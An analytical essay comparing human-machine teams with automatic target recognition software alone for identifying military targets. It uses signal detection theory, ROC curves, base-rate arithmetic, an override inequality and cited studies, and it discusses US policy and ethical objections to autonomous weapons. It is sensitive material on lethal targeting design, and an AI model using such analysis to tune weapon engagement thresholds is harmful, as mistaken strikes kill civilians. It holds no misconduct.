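# Do human-machine teams identify targets better than machines alone?

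## The three arrangements being compared

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects or classifies possible targets in sensor data, such as images from a thermal camera or an imaging radar. In many weapon systems, an operator still looks at the object the software has marked, decides whether it is an enemy vehicle, and can overrule the software's label. This is target identification, which means deciding what a detected object is, and in particular whether it is a lawful target, a friend or a civilian.

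People disagree about what the operator adds to the decision. If machines identify targets more accurately than people do, requiring a human decision may add errors, some of them fatal. But if people catch the machine's mistakes, removing the operators may lead to deaths instead. The defence analyst Paul Scharre raised both possibilities as open questions at the outset of his remarks to a United Nations expert group. Delegating targeting to machines, he said, might make war more precise and humane, or it might bring more accidents and less human responsibility (Scharre, 2017, *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*).

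In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the same UN group, the United States listed automating target identification among the ways to reduce risk to civilians. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, reports proponents' broader claim that autonomous weapons could outperform human-operated ones and harm civilians less. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, quoted in Reason's *Killer Robots*, thinks the technology may save noncombatants "if done correctly".

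Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for keeping the person, though his own example does not support this well. In August 2009, his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, so he authorized fire. It went to the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos grants that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the lethal decision in close ground combat, because he thinks reading intent in a cluttered street takes judgment that computation cannot supply. He allows that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude. His story is a reasonable argument for giving the person a machine, but it doesn't show whether adding a person improves on the machine alone,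 which is the question in dispute.

### What the software does

*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes a generic algorithm that first removes noise from the image and corrects dead pixels. It then marks regions that might hold a target, extracts features such as shape and movement, and compares those features with stored models.

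The output can be more or less specific. Detection separates a target from the clutter around it. Classification separates a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, and recognition separates a tank from a truck. Identification, as engineers use the word, separates one model from another, such as an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. Deciding whether to engage requires more than knowing the vehicle's model, because a T-72 may belong to an ally and a pickup truck may carry fighters or a family. Ratches lists determining the intent of a detected human among the hardest tasks. A machine that scores very well on vehicle types may therefore still be poor at telling lawful targets from everything else.

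Ratches also distinguishes fully automatic recognition, as in a missile seeker's final approach, from aided target recognition, in which software marks the image and a human makes the final decision. The clearest benefit he reports for aided recognition is speed, with operators using the software acquiring targets in about a tenth of the time that people needed alone. He judges reliability unacceptable in all but a few military situations, but concedes that he could hardly substantiate this without classified literature. His judgment is also fifteen years old, so it is weak evidence against current image classifiers.

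### One vehicle, several kinds of team

A person working alone sees the sensor image without the software's marks. When the machine works alone, its output is used without human review. In a human-machine team, both contribute to one identification decision. "Team" covers several quite different procedures, which vary in which of the machine's errors a person has a chance to correct.

Suppose a drone's thermal camera picks up a civilian lorry carrying steel pipes. The software scores it 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a rocket launcher. Because the software reports anything above 0.6 as a target, it reports the lorry.

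The machine alone labels the lorry a target because the lorry's score of 0.7 exceeds the threshold of 0.6. A person alone gets an unmarked image and may never notice the shape. If she does, she has only her own eyes and training to tell pipes from launch tubes.

In a team where the machine advises, the operator sees the image with a box around the lorry and the label "launcher, 0.7". Nothing happens until she decides. Ratches calls this aided recognition, and it is the arrangement that researchers outside the military mostly study. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found that in more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after receiving the machine's input.

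A veto is narrower because the operator can stop an engagement but never start one. She may save the lorry, but she can do nothing about a real launcher that the machine scored at 0.5 and passed over. Vetoes also differ in what happens if she doesn't respond. In one version, the weapon fires unless she intervenes in time. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy document known as Directive 3000.09, calls this an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further input but lets an operator intervene and terminate the engagement. In the other version, the machine nominates the lorry and the weapon doesn't fire until she consents. She can refuse the strike in both versions, but if she is distracted for thirty seconds, the lorry's driver is killed only in the first.

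Under full override, the operator can cancel the machine's designation of the lorry and can also designate the launcher that the machine passed over. Of the three arrangements, this gives her the most scope both to correct the machine's errors and to introduce her own.

Under deferral, a rule sends some cases to the person and leaves the rest to the machine. The machine might decide cases scoring below 0.3 or above 0.9 by itself and send the rest to the operator. The lorry, at 0.7, would go to her. If its pipes had looked a little more like launch tubes and it had scored 0.95, the machine would have decided without her. According to Reason, the legal scholar Peter Margulies has made a similar proposal, that a weapon should be able to request a review of its proposed targets by human commanders in ambiguous situations. Under a related rule in Directive 3000.09, a system that cannot complete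 an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must either terminate it or obtain more operator input. That rule applies only when the system cannot stay within the commander's limits, so it would not catch a confident misidentification inside them.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Suppose an operator and a machine each label 200 vehicles, of which 100 are enemy launchers and 100 are civilian lorries. The operator alone labels 160 correctly, and the machine alone labels 180 correctly. When they work together with full override, the operator reverses 10 of the machine's 20 errors but also 18 of its 180 correct labels, so the team labels 172 correctly.

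Is the team a success? It beats the unaided operator by 12 vehicles, and Vaccaro and colleagues would call that human augmentation: the team does better than the person alone. It loses to the machine by 8, because the operator reversed more right labels than wrong ones. So it fails the stricter test of complementarity, which requires the team to do better than both the person alone and the machine alone. (Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy.)

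Many studies compare the team only with the unaided person. In the example, such a study would report the operator's 160 and the team's 172 but not the machine's 180, and a reader could easily conclude that the operator and the machine make each other better. Vaccaro and colleagues note that measuring augmentation makes sense when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the practical choice is then between a person with the machine and a person without it. An army that must keep an operator should compare 172 with 160, but one that wants to know whether the operator makes identification more accurate has to compare 172 with 180.

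### Two kinds of error

A count of correct labels does not distinguish missed targets from false alarms. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer calls targets, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the observer calls targets. In the example, missing a launcher lowers the hit rate, and calling a lorry a target raises the false alarm rate.

Suppose the operator's corrections and mistakes are each split evenly between launchers and lorries. She finds 5 of the 10 launchers that the machine missed and clears 5 of the 10 lorries that it wrongly marked as targets. She also rejects 9 launchers that the machine had identified correctly and marks as targets 9 lorries that it had correctly ruled out. If she has only a veto, she still clears the 5 lorries and rejects the 9 launchers, but she can't add the 5 missed launchers or the 9 lorries.

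| Arrangement | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 20% | 160 |
| Machine alone | 90% | 10% | 180 |
| Team with full override | 86% | 14% | 172 |
| Team with veto only | 81% | 5% | 176 |

The veto looks attractive here because it halves the number of lorries that the weapon would hit, although it identifies fewer vehicles correctly than the machine alone. The rates mix two properties of an observer, and separating them helps show what the operator has contributed.

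Sensitivity is how well an observer separates targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily the observer says "target". The response criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before saying it. Someone who calls every vehicle a launcher has a perfect hit rate but no sensitivity. Tightening the criterion lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. For a machine, the criterion is the threshold, which was 0.6 in the lorry's case. Engineers plot the two rates at different thresholds as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A better machine has a higher curve, whereas making the same machine more cautious only moves it to another point on its existing curve.

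The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal bell curve. In the standard model, the evidence from targets and the evidence from non-targets follow bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres. d′ is 1.68 for the person alone, 2.56 for the machine alone, 2.16 for the team with full override, and 2.52 for the team with a veto.

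So the veto has left sensitivity roughly where it was, or slightly lower, and has made the system more cautious. The machine could have done that without her. On the same model, raising its threshold until only 5% of lorries set it off would leave a hit rate of about 82%, a shade better than the veto's 81%. A study that reports fewer false alarms after adding a human check has not yet shown that the human can tell lorries from launchers. It needs to compare the team with a machine at an equally strict setting. (Whether the stricter setting is the right one depends on what each kind of error costs and on the base rate, the share of examined objects that really are targets.)

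### Following the machine and rejecting it

Under full override, the operator left ten of the machine's errors uncorrected. Some of these may be due to automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing what it failed to flag. She might mistake pipes for launch tubes because the machine marked them "launcher", or skip a corner of the image because the machine marked nothing there. But she might have misread the same ten vehicles without the machine. To tell automation bias from ordinary mistakes, a researcher has to find out what people decide about the same images without the advice.

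The 18 correct labels that she reversed are cases of disuse, which means rejecting machine advice that would have improved the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues describe much the same two failures as overreliance and underreliance. In overreliance, people treat the machine's suggestions as strong guidelines and stop looking for more information. In underreliance, they ignore suggestions because they dislike automation. The obvious remedies work against each other. Telling operators to trust the machine less will presumably reduce automation bias but increase disuse, unless they can also learn which outputs to distrust.

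In the extreme case of automation bias, the operator approves everything, so the team identifies the same targets as the machine alone. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported a similar concern from a congressional hearing in September 2026, where witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

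### What policy requires, and why accuracy is not the only ground

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, but senior officials must approve autonomous weapons, outside a few exempt classes, before formal development and again before fielding.

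The phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A draft bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would write the requirement into law and add some detail, including means for operators to supervise a system and terminate its action. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the U.S. government interprets the requirement to mean that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On that reading, a weapon with no human check on individual targets could satisfy the policy, provided it reliably hits what its commander meant it to hit.

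Many defenders of human control would reject that reading regardless of the error rates. Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that there is a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Human Rights Watch objects that nobody may be held responsible for a wrongful killing, because it is hard to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine she cannot understand, or to hold its programmers liable in civil law.

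Heyns (2017), writing on human rights law, distinguishes the question of whether machines can target properly from whether they should have the power of life and death over humans at all. Evidence about accuracy bears on the first question, since he considers force without proper targeting arbitrary and a violation of the right to life. It cannot settle the second, which concerns dignity as well as life. Heyns expects the hardest case to arise if autonomous weapons clearly surpass human targeting and could save many lives, because involving a person, as dignity and accountability seem to require, would then cause additional deaths.

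## Choosing the error measure

Heyns's hard case requires someone to be able to tell when a machine has surpassed human targeting, which depends partly on how they count errors. A machine with a human veto can do better than the machine alone on one measure and worse on another, even if the operator's decisions are the same.

### A veto over two machines

Suppose a sensor examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are targets. The machine has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so on average it nominates 45 of the 50 targets and 47.5 of the 950 other objects. If nobody intervenes, the weapon engages everything the machine nominates. If an operator with a veto passes 90% of the correct nominations and stops 60% of the wrong ones, the weapon engages an average of 40.5 targets and 19 other objects.

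Later the army buys a better machine. It still finds 90% of the targets, but its false alarm rate is only 0.2%. We assume the operator vetoes at the same rates as before.

| Arrangement | Hits | Missed targets | False engagements | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine alone | 45 | 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| First machine with veto | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19 | 28.5 |
| Better machine alone | 45 | 5 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
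| Better machine with veto | 40.5 | 9.5 | 0.76 | 10.3 |

With the first machine, the veto loses 4.5 hits and prevents 28.5 false engagements, so it would be worth having even if a missed target were six times as bad as a false engagement. With the better machine, the veto still loses 4.5 hits but prevents only 1.14 of the 1.9 false engagements, so total errors go up. It is then worth having only if a false engagement is more than about four times as bad as a missed target (4.5 / 1.14 ≈ 3.9).

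In both cases, an army could truthfully announce that human review had cut wrongful engagements by 60%, and a critic could truthfully reply that the review had lowered the hit rate from 90% to 81%.

### Base rates

In that example, one object in twenty was a target. If 500 of 1,000 objects are targets instead, the first machine alone makes 75 errors (50 misses and 25 false engagements). When the same operator can veto its decisions, there are 105 errors (95 misses and 10 false engagements). The veto now raises errors by 40%, whereas it nearly halved them when targets were rare, although neither the machine's rates nor the operator's have changed. When a quarter of the objects are targets, the veto leaves the total number of errors the same.

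This happens because a veto helps only when the nomination is wrong. About half of the first machine's nominations are wrong when one object in twenty is a target, but only about one in twenty is wrong when half the objects are targets. In the second case, the operator spends nearly all her time reviewing correct nominations, where any veto is a mistake.

In real searches, targets may be far rarer than one in twenty. *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a study for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, models wide-area search on the assumption that false alarms make up nearly all of the checking work. Its example is an aircraft that searches 4,000 square kilometres an hour. Elsewhere, the study gives a rate of about one false alarm per square kilometre for the radar algorithms of the time when set to find 90% of targets. Together, these figures imply 4,000 false alarms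 an hour. If the sensor has to stop searching for one minute to check each of them, its effective coverage falls to about 59 square kilometres an hour under the study's formula. The algorithms are two decades old, but the same calculation applies to any detector used to find rare targets.

### ROC curves

Dougherty's study illustrates the ROC curve with the task of picking out the boys in a mixed group by height alone. A threshold of 6 feet 3 inches picks out 5% of the boys and none of the girls. A threshold of 6 feet 1 inch picks out 20% of the boys and 1% of the girls, and one low enough to pick out 99% of the boys also picks out 90% of the girls. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, with the percentage of girls picked out on the horizontal axis and the percentage of boys on the vertical axis.

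If the boys came from a basketball team and the girls from a gymnastics team, the curve would look much better, even though the method had not improved. The curve therefore depends on the test set as well as the detector. The study also calls it meaningless to claim a detection rate without a false alarm rate, or the reverse.

Researchers can't adjust a person's threshold directly, so they ask people how sure they are. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, a US Air Force report, gives an example with 100 images that contain a target and 100 that don't. The observer rates each image from 4 (target definitely present) to 1 (definitely not present). If only a 4 counts as "yes", the observer has 50% hits and 5% false alarms. If a 3 also counts, the figures are 75% and 25%, and if a 2 counts as well, they are 90% and 55%. One session therefore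 gives three points on the observer's curve.

As in the earlier example with 200 vehicles, a stricter threshold would do about as well as the operator's veto, or better. At her 2% false alarm rate, the first machine alone would identify 80.9% of the targets on the bell-curve model, compared with 81% with her veto. At the 0.08% false alarm rate she achieves with the better machine, that machine alone would identify 84%, compared with 81% with her veto.

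In fact, if all errors count alike, the first machine's threshold was in the wrong place to begin with. Raise it until the false alarm rate is about 0.7%, and the hit rate falls to about 68%, but total errors fall to about 23, fewer than the 28.5 with the veto. (The operator might also do better with a machine at some other setting. A full comparison gives each arrangement its best one.)

### Curves that use a count

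An ROC curve requires a false alarm rate, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of opportunities for one. In a video of open country, it isn't clear how to count those opportunities. As Turner points out, almost any patch of the image as large as a target is an opportunity for a false alarm, so the denominator is enormous and the rate is uninformative.

Engineers who test ATR therefore often plot the hit rate against a count of false alarms. They may count false alarms per report from the machine or, according to Ratches, per square kilometre for airborne sensors and per square degree of view for ground combat. To draw the curve, they sort the machine's detections from most to least confident and start at the bottom left. Each hit moves the line up a step, and each false alarm moves it right a step. A good detector's line climbs steeply because its most confident detections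 are nearly all hits.

Weber (2005), in *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection*, describes an algorithm that found most of the targets that people found in infrared images. However, its confidence had little to do with whether it was right, and it produced many more false alarms than people did at any useful level of performance.

Turner used this kind of curve because the Air Force already had machine results in that form. In 1993 an F-16 had recorded infrared video of military vehicles on test ranges, and an Air Force laboratory had run three ATR devices on the recordings. To judge how much the devices might help a pilot, the laboratory needed to know how well people did on the same video. The usual signal detection experiment shows people still images with one target or none, so its results could not be compared with the mach`results. The laboratory also had no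 d′ for the machines. Turner therefore adapted the machines' measure to people and used d′ to check that the adaptation worked.

Twelve observers, ten of them familiar with infrared imagery, watched approaches to the vehicles from four distances at a humid range in Florida and a desert range in California. They spent about five seconds per clip touching the screen wherever they saw a target, starting with the one they were surest of. For each observer and condition, Turner pooled the first touches across clips, then the second touches, and so on, using this order in place of a machine's confidence score. In a later stretch of video, the observers rated marked squares on the four-step scale. Turner then compared the hit rate at two false alarms with d′e, a variant of d′ that he used because the data did not fit d′'s assumption of equally wide bell curves.

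Across the eight combinations of distance and site, the two measures had a correlation of 0.89, which Turner took as validating the new method. The correlation supports the method less than it seems to, because both measures fall as targets get further away, and any two measures that do so will correlate. The correlation was 0.99 in Florida but 0.62 in California, where it was not statistically significant. The two measures also ranked the distances differently in California, where the observers had their highest hit rate at four to five kilometres, by a small margin, but their second-lowest d′e. Turner rechecked the clips and the data and could not explain this result.

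The report did not compare people with the three devices. Turner left that to later work.

### What a fair comparison needs

The person and the machine should face the same cases. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, make matched trials one of their three principles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that both should get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. It also proposes drawing the human sample from the general population of adults with at least a secondary education. That suits its purpose but would be wrong for a weapon, because the alternative to the machine is a trained operator.

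The mix of cases can decide the result. At two false alarms, Turner's observers found 95% of the Florida targets from two to three kilometres away, but only 45% from eight to nine. *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* (2024) found AI more accurate than people at long range in long-wave infrared, so a test that used only nearby targets could miss the machine's main advantage. In comparisons of people with and without the machine's help, Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, insist on separating the effect of the help from everything else that affects performance. For example, an analyst who sees an image a second time, with the software's marks on it, may do better only because she remembers it.

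Operating points should match too. Turner chose to compare observers at two false alarms after seeing that most of their curves levelled off near there. That point is sensible for comparing people with one another, but it could be unfair to a machine whose curve keeps rising. Publishing the whole curve would solve this problem.

The base rate of targets in a test should resemble the one in the field. Half of Turner's rated squares contained a target, and he told observers that every scene held between one and nine. A drone over a motorway may pass thousands of lorries and no launchers. Anyone can recalculate the totals for a different base rate, as in the veto example, but the result holds only if operators behave the same way when they don't expect a target in every clip, which seems doubtful.

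Time per decision is harder to equalize. Turner's three devices reported 30, 3 and 1 times a second, or roughly 150, 15 and 5 times for each report a person made. Averaging false alarms over reports puts the devices and people on the same scale, but the devices still had more chances to detect a target. The right time limit is the time the weapon would allow. A study that gives an operator a minute overstates what she adds if she would have five seconds in combat, while a five-second test understates it if the strike could wait an hour.

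Studies also have to decide how to score "unsure" answers. Suppose an operator is unsure about 20 objects out of 100 and gets 76 of the other 80 right, while the machine has to label all 100 and gets 90 right. If the study leaves out only the operator's unsure answers, she appears to win, 95% to 90%. But if the machine got only 14 of those 20 difficult objects right, it also got 76 of the other 80 right, so the two did equally well on the objects they both labelled. In a weapon, "unsure" should usually mean "don't fire", so a study can score it as a "no", which is a miss if the object was a target and a correct rejection if it wasn't.

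Finally, studies should break down errors by what each object really was, so that readers can judge whom each kind of error could harm and how badly. The rate of one false alarm per square kilometre in Dougherty's study covers only clutter, the background objects in a landscape. At the same setting, the algorithms mistook half of the non-target vehicles they were shown for targets, and 90% of those that were the size of a target. Dougherty warns that these could be civilian or allied vehicles. A count per square kilometre would give a boulder and a bus equal weight. False alarms can also harm the side that fires, because, as Ratches notes, shooting at a false target gives away the shooter's position. If an operator misses a launcher, it may later be used to kill soldiers or civilians.

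### The same mistake many times

Even a breakdown by type of victim may not be enough, because it also matters how the errors are distributed. Suppose a group of operators and a machine each wrongly engage 20 lorries out of 1,000. The operators hit lorries that were far off or half hidden by dust, so a number of owners lose one or two each. The machine hits only water tankers of one model, because it misclassifies their pipework as launch tubes. One relief agency owns all of these tankers, and losing them cuts off a town's water.

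Every aircraft that carries the software has the same fault, so it will make the same mistake. If several aircraft meet tankers on the same afternoon, all 20 strikes may happen before anyone has investigated the first.

A second opinion helps much less when errors are repeated than when they are independent. If three operators each have a false alarm rate of 10% and err independently, a majority vote among them has a false alarm rate of 2.8%. Three copies of the same software run on the same image still have a rate of 10%, because they all give the same answer. Weber found that combining people's judgements by majority vote significantly reduced false alarms, which suggests that their errors were at least partly independent. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent in a real unit, where operators have had the same training and often the same briefing that morning.

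Repeated errors, however, are easier to find, and one correction can fix every copy. According to Dougherty's study, the surest way to reduce false alarms on non-target vehicles was to include examples of such vehicles in training. No single correction can fix 20 unrelated lapses by 20 tired people. How much more harm the machine's errors do will depend largely on how soon someone notices the pattern and whether they can stop the strikes while they fix it.

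### A single score

A natural way to settle comparisons like the one between the better machine and the veto is to give each error a cost:

cost = w × false engagements + missed targets

Here w is the number of missed targets that count as much as one wrongful engagement, and the best arrangement is the one with the lowest weighted error. For the better machine, the machine alone is best at w = 1, with a weighted error of 6.9 against 10.3 for the veto. At w = 10 the veto is best, with 17.1 against 24 for the machine alone.

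Engineers can also use the score to choose the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly adds both hits and false engagements, and is worthwhile as long as the added hits exceed w times the added false engagements. With 19 non-targets for every target, the best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve equals 19w.

The strongest reason to use a weight is that every threshold implies one anyway. On the bell-curve model, the first machine's setting is the best available only if one missed target is as bad as about eleven wrongful engagements. Few armies would endorse that ratio in writing, but an army that fielded the machine at that setting would be acting as if it accepted it. The implied weight may also depend partly on something unrelated to the value of lives, such as the supply of munitions. Turner describes one pilot with unlimited munitions and orders to fire at anything that remotely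 resembles a target, and another with few munitions and orders to fire only when certain.

The objection is that w is a moral judgement, and that a formula makes it look like an engineering parameter. No trial on a test range can measure how many launchers must be stopped to justify killing one lorry driver. A wrongful engagement harms the driver, who has no say, for the benefit of the soldiers whom the launcher would have hit. Someone may refuse to name any rate if they think that killing a person by mistake wrongs him in a way that failing to stop an enemy does not wrong the enemy's victims.

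In practice, no single number fits every case. A launcher aimed at a city matters more than one in a repair yard. Dougherty notes that errors have different consequences at different stages of an attack: a false alarm during surveillance may waste a minute of an analyst's time, while one when a weapon is about to fire may kill someone.

Some engineers avoid an explicit w by setting a limit on false alarms and then finding as many targets as they can within it. According to Ratches, most ATR algorithms work this way. But choosing the limit is the same kind of moral judgement as choosing w.

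The objection is right about who should set the weight, and it gives engineers good reason not to hide one in their code, but it doesn't show that a weight is unnecessary. A study can leave the choice to others by publishing the counts for each arrangement and the weight at which the ranking changes. For the veto over the better machine, that weight is 3.9. A commander or a legislature can debate whether a wrongful engagement is worse than about four missed targets without understanding ROC curves.

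## When theory says an override should help

The conditions under which an override helps are easiest to see when all errors count equally. They are hard to meet, and they get harder as the machine improves.

### The override inequality

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its identifications wrong. An operator with full override corrects a share c of those errors, but she also reverses a share f of the outputs that were right. The team's error rate is then

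team error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the machine errors she leaves standing, and the second is the errors she adds. The machine alone has an error rate of e, so the team does better only if

ec > (1 − e)f

In the earlier example with 200 vehicles, the machine mislabeled 10% of them. The operator corrected half of its errors but reversed 10% of its correct labels, so she removed errors on 5% of the vehicles and added errors on 9%. She would have broken even if she had reversed only 5.6% of the correct labels, or one in 18.

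If the machine's error rate falls to 1% and she still corrects half of its errors, the limit on f falls to about 0.5%, or one correct output in 198. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is about 0.05%, or one in 1,998. Catching every error instead of half would only double these limits. (If errors differ in cost, the same comparison applies to the harm she prevents and the harm she adds.)

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a condition for complementarity without assuming anything about how people reach or combine judgements. Half of it is the override inequality in other notation. They also give counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in five of the studies), and then made a final diagnosis. The counts are enough to work out e, c and f:

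| Study | AI's error rate (e) | AI errors corrected (c) | Correct answers spoiled (f) | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| Heartbeat ECG | 30% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Spinal X-ray | 22% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% |
| Bleeding, endoscopy | 17% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 19% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
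| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

The override helped in the studies of spinal X-rays, colitis and colorectal lesions. In all three, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the team was more accurate than either. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team's accuracy fell between the two.

Campagner and colleagues suggest that the four failures show a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee MRI figures don't fit that explanation well, because the radiologists corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than the colitis or colorectal readers. Their problem was that they rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed with them. They kept their first answer 91% of the time when it was right and 84% when it was wrong. The colorectal readers kept 64% of their right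 answers and only 23% of their wrong ones, so they gained from the AI even though they corrected fewer of its errors.

Suppose those colorectal readers, who had the lowest f of the seven groups, worked with an AI that was wrong only 1% of the time. If they still reversed 5.5% of its correct answers, they would raise the error rate to more than 5%, even if they caught every error it made. They would probably reverse a better AI's answers less often once they had learned how good it was. But if they caught half of its errors, they would have to reverse its correct answers about one-eleventh as often to be as accurate as the AI alone.

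### Opportunity and risk

The inequality describes what a team did. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares the person's and the machine's separate answers to show what the team could have done. The opportunity is the share of cases that only the person gets right, and the risk is the share that only the machine gets right.

A perfect selector would pick the right answer whenever the person or the machine had it. Its accuracy would equal the machine's accuracy plus the opportunity, which is also the person's accuracy plus the risk. Its gain over the person or the machine, whichever is more accurate, would therefore be the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

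Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions (the opportunity), and Sonnet was right and the committees wrong on 15.5% (the risk). A perfect selector, which always picks the right answer when the two disagree, would therefore have been right on 78.0%.

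That is a large gain, but the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. The possible gain cannot exceed the machine's error rate, so if the machine is wrong 1% of the time, even a perfect selector gains at most one percentage point.

The opportunity also shrank when people saw the machine's suggestions first. Unaided committees were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, while committees that chose from a list of its suggested answers were right on only 20.6%. With a different form of help from Google's Gemini, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Total accuracy barely changed, because people did better on the questions the models got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and can't establish that the assistance caused the drop. Still, an operator in a weapon system usually sees the software's box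 and label before she forms a view, so tests of her unaided judgement may overstate how many errors she would correct.

### Pooling two observers

How much an override can help depends on how often the person and the machine fail on the same cases. Signal detection theory gives an upper limit on how well two observers can perform together, given how much their errors overlap.

Suppose the noise in the machine's and the person's readings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as in the model behind d′. On average, the machine's readings are dₘ higher for targets than for non-targets, and the person's are dₕ higher. Let ρ be the correlation between the machine's noise and the person's.

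Part of the person's noise is predictable from the machine's. Subtracting ρ times the machine's reading from hers removes that part. The remainder has noise unrelated to the machine's, with a variance of 1 − ρ², and separates targets from non-targets by dₕ − ρdₘ. The squared sensitivities of independent readings add, so the best possible team has

d′² = dₘ² + (dₕ − ρdₘ)² / (1 − ρ²) = (dₘ² + dₕ² − 2ρdₘdₕ) / (1 − ρ²)

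If a machine has dₘ = 3, a much weaker person has dₕ = 1, and their noise is independent, the team's d′ is √10, or about 3.16. With equal numbers of targets and non-targets, the machine alone would be wrong 6.7% of the time, the person alone 31%, and the team 5.7%. So a person who errs nearly five times as often as the machine could still remove about a seventh of its errors.

If ρ is 1/3, however, the team's d′ is exactly 3, and the person adds nothing. To see why, imagine ten equally good, independent clues. The machine has nine of them, which gives it a d′ of √9 = 3. A person who has only the tenth clue has a d′ of 1, and the two together have all ten. But if her one clue is among the machine's nine, the correlation is 1/3 and the team still has only nine clues. (Above 1/3 the formula rises again, because the ideal combination then counts the person's "target" reading as evidence against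 a target. No ordinary override works like that.)

This kind of analysis comes from research on alarms and hearing. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alerts, credits Pollack and Madans (1964) with the first work on such teams and Sorkin and Woods with the first detailed analysis. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, examined factories, flight decks and power plants where an automated alarm supports a human monitor. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, calculated the highest performance a group can achieve given each member's sensitivity, and the formula for two observers is the smallest case.

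Real teams fall short of the ideal in at least two ways. The formula assumes that the person and the machine each pass on their full reading. If each says only "target" or "not a target" in the example, the best rule is to always follow the machine, because it is right in most disagreements.

The formula also assumes that the team weights the two readings optimally. With independent noise, the machine's reading should count three times as much as the person's. If the team weights them equally, d′ falls to 2.83, below the machine's 3. People may give the machine even less weight than that, since *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people often underuse imperfect aids.

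Independent errors matter much more when targets are rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. When one of them flags a patient, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the other also flags the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83%.

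At the same rates, if 1,000 of a million objects are targets, the machine alone nominates 700 targets and 9,990 other objects. An operator with a veto would let through 490 of those targets and about 100 of the other objects. The team would then make about 610 errors, counting the 510 targets it missed. On the bell-curve model, no threshold would get the machine alone below about 900 errors, so this veto reduces errors more than a stricter threshold could, unlike the vetoes in the earlier examples.

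Human and machine errors in target identification are probably not close to independent. An operator who looks at the same thermal image as the software faces the same fog and the same half-hidden vehicle. In Shi and colleagues' study, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between the two models but far from zero. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that the errors in forecasts by humans and OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiment results.

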